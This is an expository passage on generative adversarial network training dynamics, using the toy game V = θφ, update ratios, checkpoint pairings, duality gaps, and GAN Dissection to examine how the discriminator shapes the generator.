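Freezing one network is the most direct way to see what the other contributes. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser tool that lets users do this with two-dimensional points. If the user updates only the generator, the generated points first move towards the real ones and then overshoot them, because they follow the frozen discriminator's gradient towards regions it classifies as real rather than towards the real points. Updating only the discriminator leaves the points in place but corrects the boundary, so the next generator updates move the points in a better direction.

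The same thing happens in the game V = θφ. If φ is frozen at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, θ falls by 0.05 each step. Starting from 1, it reaches the equilibrium value of 0 after 20 steps and then continues past it. Kahng and colleagues presented their case as an illustration for learners and did not measure how quickly a frozen discriminator's gradient becomes misleading. One could measure this by copying a GAN partway through training, freezing the discriminator in one copy, and recording when the two generators start to differ in quality.

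A less drastic option is to update one network more often than the other. Sidheekh and colleagues produced their different outcomes on the clusters of points this way. With the original GAN loss and equal learning rates, training converged with one discriminator update per generator update, suffered mode collapse with fifteen, and diverged with the reverse ratio. But a smaller advantage for the discriminator can be useful. In an example from Kahng and colleagues, training converged faster with three discriminator updates per generator update than with one.

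In another of their examples, the generated points oscillated around the real ones. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate made the oscillation worse, while lowering the generator's made it subside. The small game V = θφ cannot explain this difference. With separate step sizes h₁ and h₂, the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + h₁h₂) per step, so lowering either has the same effect. The difference must come from something the game leaves out, such as the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian.

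Researchers can also pair networks from different moments in training. Grnarova and colleagues describe earlier work by Olsson and colleagues (2018), who measured how a model performs against past and future versions of its opponent. This can reveal whether training is making progress or going in circles. Suppose we save the weights of the game V = θφ at four moments, A to D, each a quarter of a circuit apart. Ignoring the slow growth, they are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At each moment, the current pair has V = 0, but some pairings across moments do not:

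| | Discriminator B (φ = 1) | Discriminator D (φ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A (θ = 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Generator C (θ = −1) | −1 | 1 |

Positive values favour the discriminator. Discriminator B beats the earlier generator A, generator C beats discriminator B, and discriminator D beats generator C. But generator A, the oldest of the four, beats discriminator D, the newest. If both networks were making lasting progress, D should beat A.

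Saved networks can also provide a rough estimate of the duality gap. Grnarova and colleagues tried using the strongest saved opponent instead of training a new one, which takes less computation. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the strongest possible opponent may never have appeared during training. As noted earlier, discriminators are also unreliable on unfamiliar images, which makes a single result in the table hard to interpret.

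### Pairs with pretrained networks

The measurements above come from GANs trained from scratch. In the fast diffusion models described earlier, the student usually starts as a copy of a trained model and most of the discriminator is often frozen, so the same measures cover different things.

Frozen weights don't change during training, so they don't appear in the Jacobian, and only the discriminator's small trainable parts contribute to the coupling. A duality gap would depend on whether the best discriminator may also change its frozen part. Allowing this may raise the gap's first term but cannot lower it, so the same pair could have a larger gap.

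In many of these models, the student's objective also includes a reconstruction loss or a similar term. We can represent this in the small game by adding 0.1θ² to the first player's loss. The coupling stays the same, but the eigenvalues change from ±i to about −0.1 ± 0.99i, so the weights spiral towards the equilibrium. An extra loss could therefore make adversarial training more stable, as long as both losses favour the same weights. We would need to measure whether real students behave this way, since their losses may well favour different weights.

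### From whole networks to neurons

Eigenvalues, path angles and duality gaps describe a pair as a whole. They can show that a GAN's training dynamics are rotating or that one network could still improve, but not which neurons are involved.

GAN Dissection comes closer to measuring how the discriminator affects the generator, by comparing the generator's fourth layer in three versions of a Progressive GAN. The second version differed from the first by giving the discriminator statistics on how much the images in each batch vary. The number of different objects, parts and materials that matched at least one generator unit was more than 40% higher in this version. The third version also normalised the activations at each position, which increased the number of matching units by a further 19%.

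The first result is evidence that changing the information available to the discriminator affects the units that develop in the generator. A likely reason, which Bau and colleagues did not test, is that batch statistics help the discriminator detect a generator that keeps producing the same few things, so the generator has to learn to produce more kinds of object. They compared only one generator of each version, so part of the difference could come from the random starting weights. They also counted units by overlap, not ablation, so the additional units may not cause the objects they match.

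The comparison also cannot link a particular discriminator neuron to a generator neuron. The off-diagonal blocks of the Jacobian contain this information for a given moment in training, but if each network has a million weights, each block has a trillion entries. A more practical method would be to change one discriminator neuron's incoming weights slightly and recompute the generator's gradient on the same batch. The generator neurons whose gradients change most are those whose next update depends most on that discriminator neuron.

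This would require only one extra gradient computation per discriminator neuron, but it would cover only a single update. Testing whether a discriminator neuron has a lasting influence on the generator would require training both networks with the neuron disabled throughout and again with it active, using several random starting points for each, and comparing the resulting generators.
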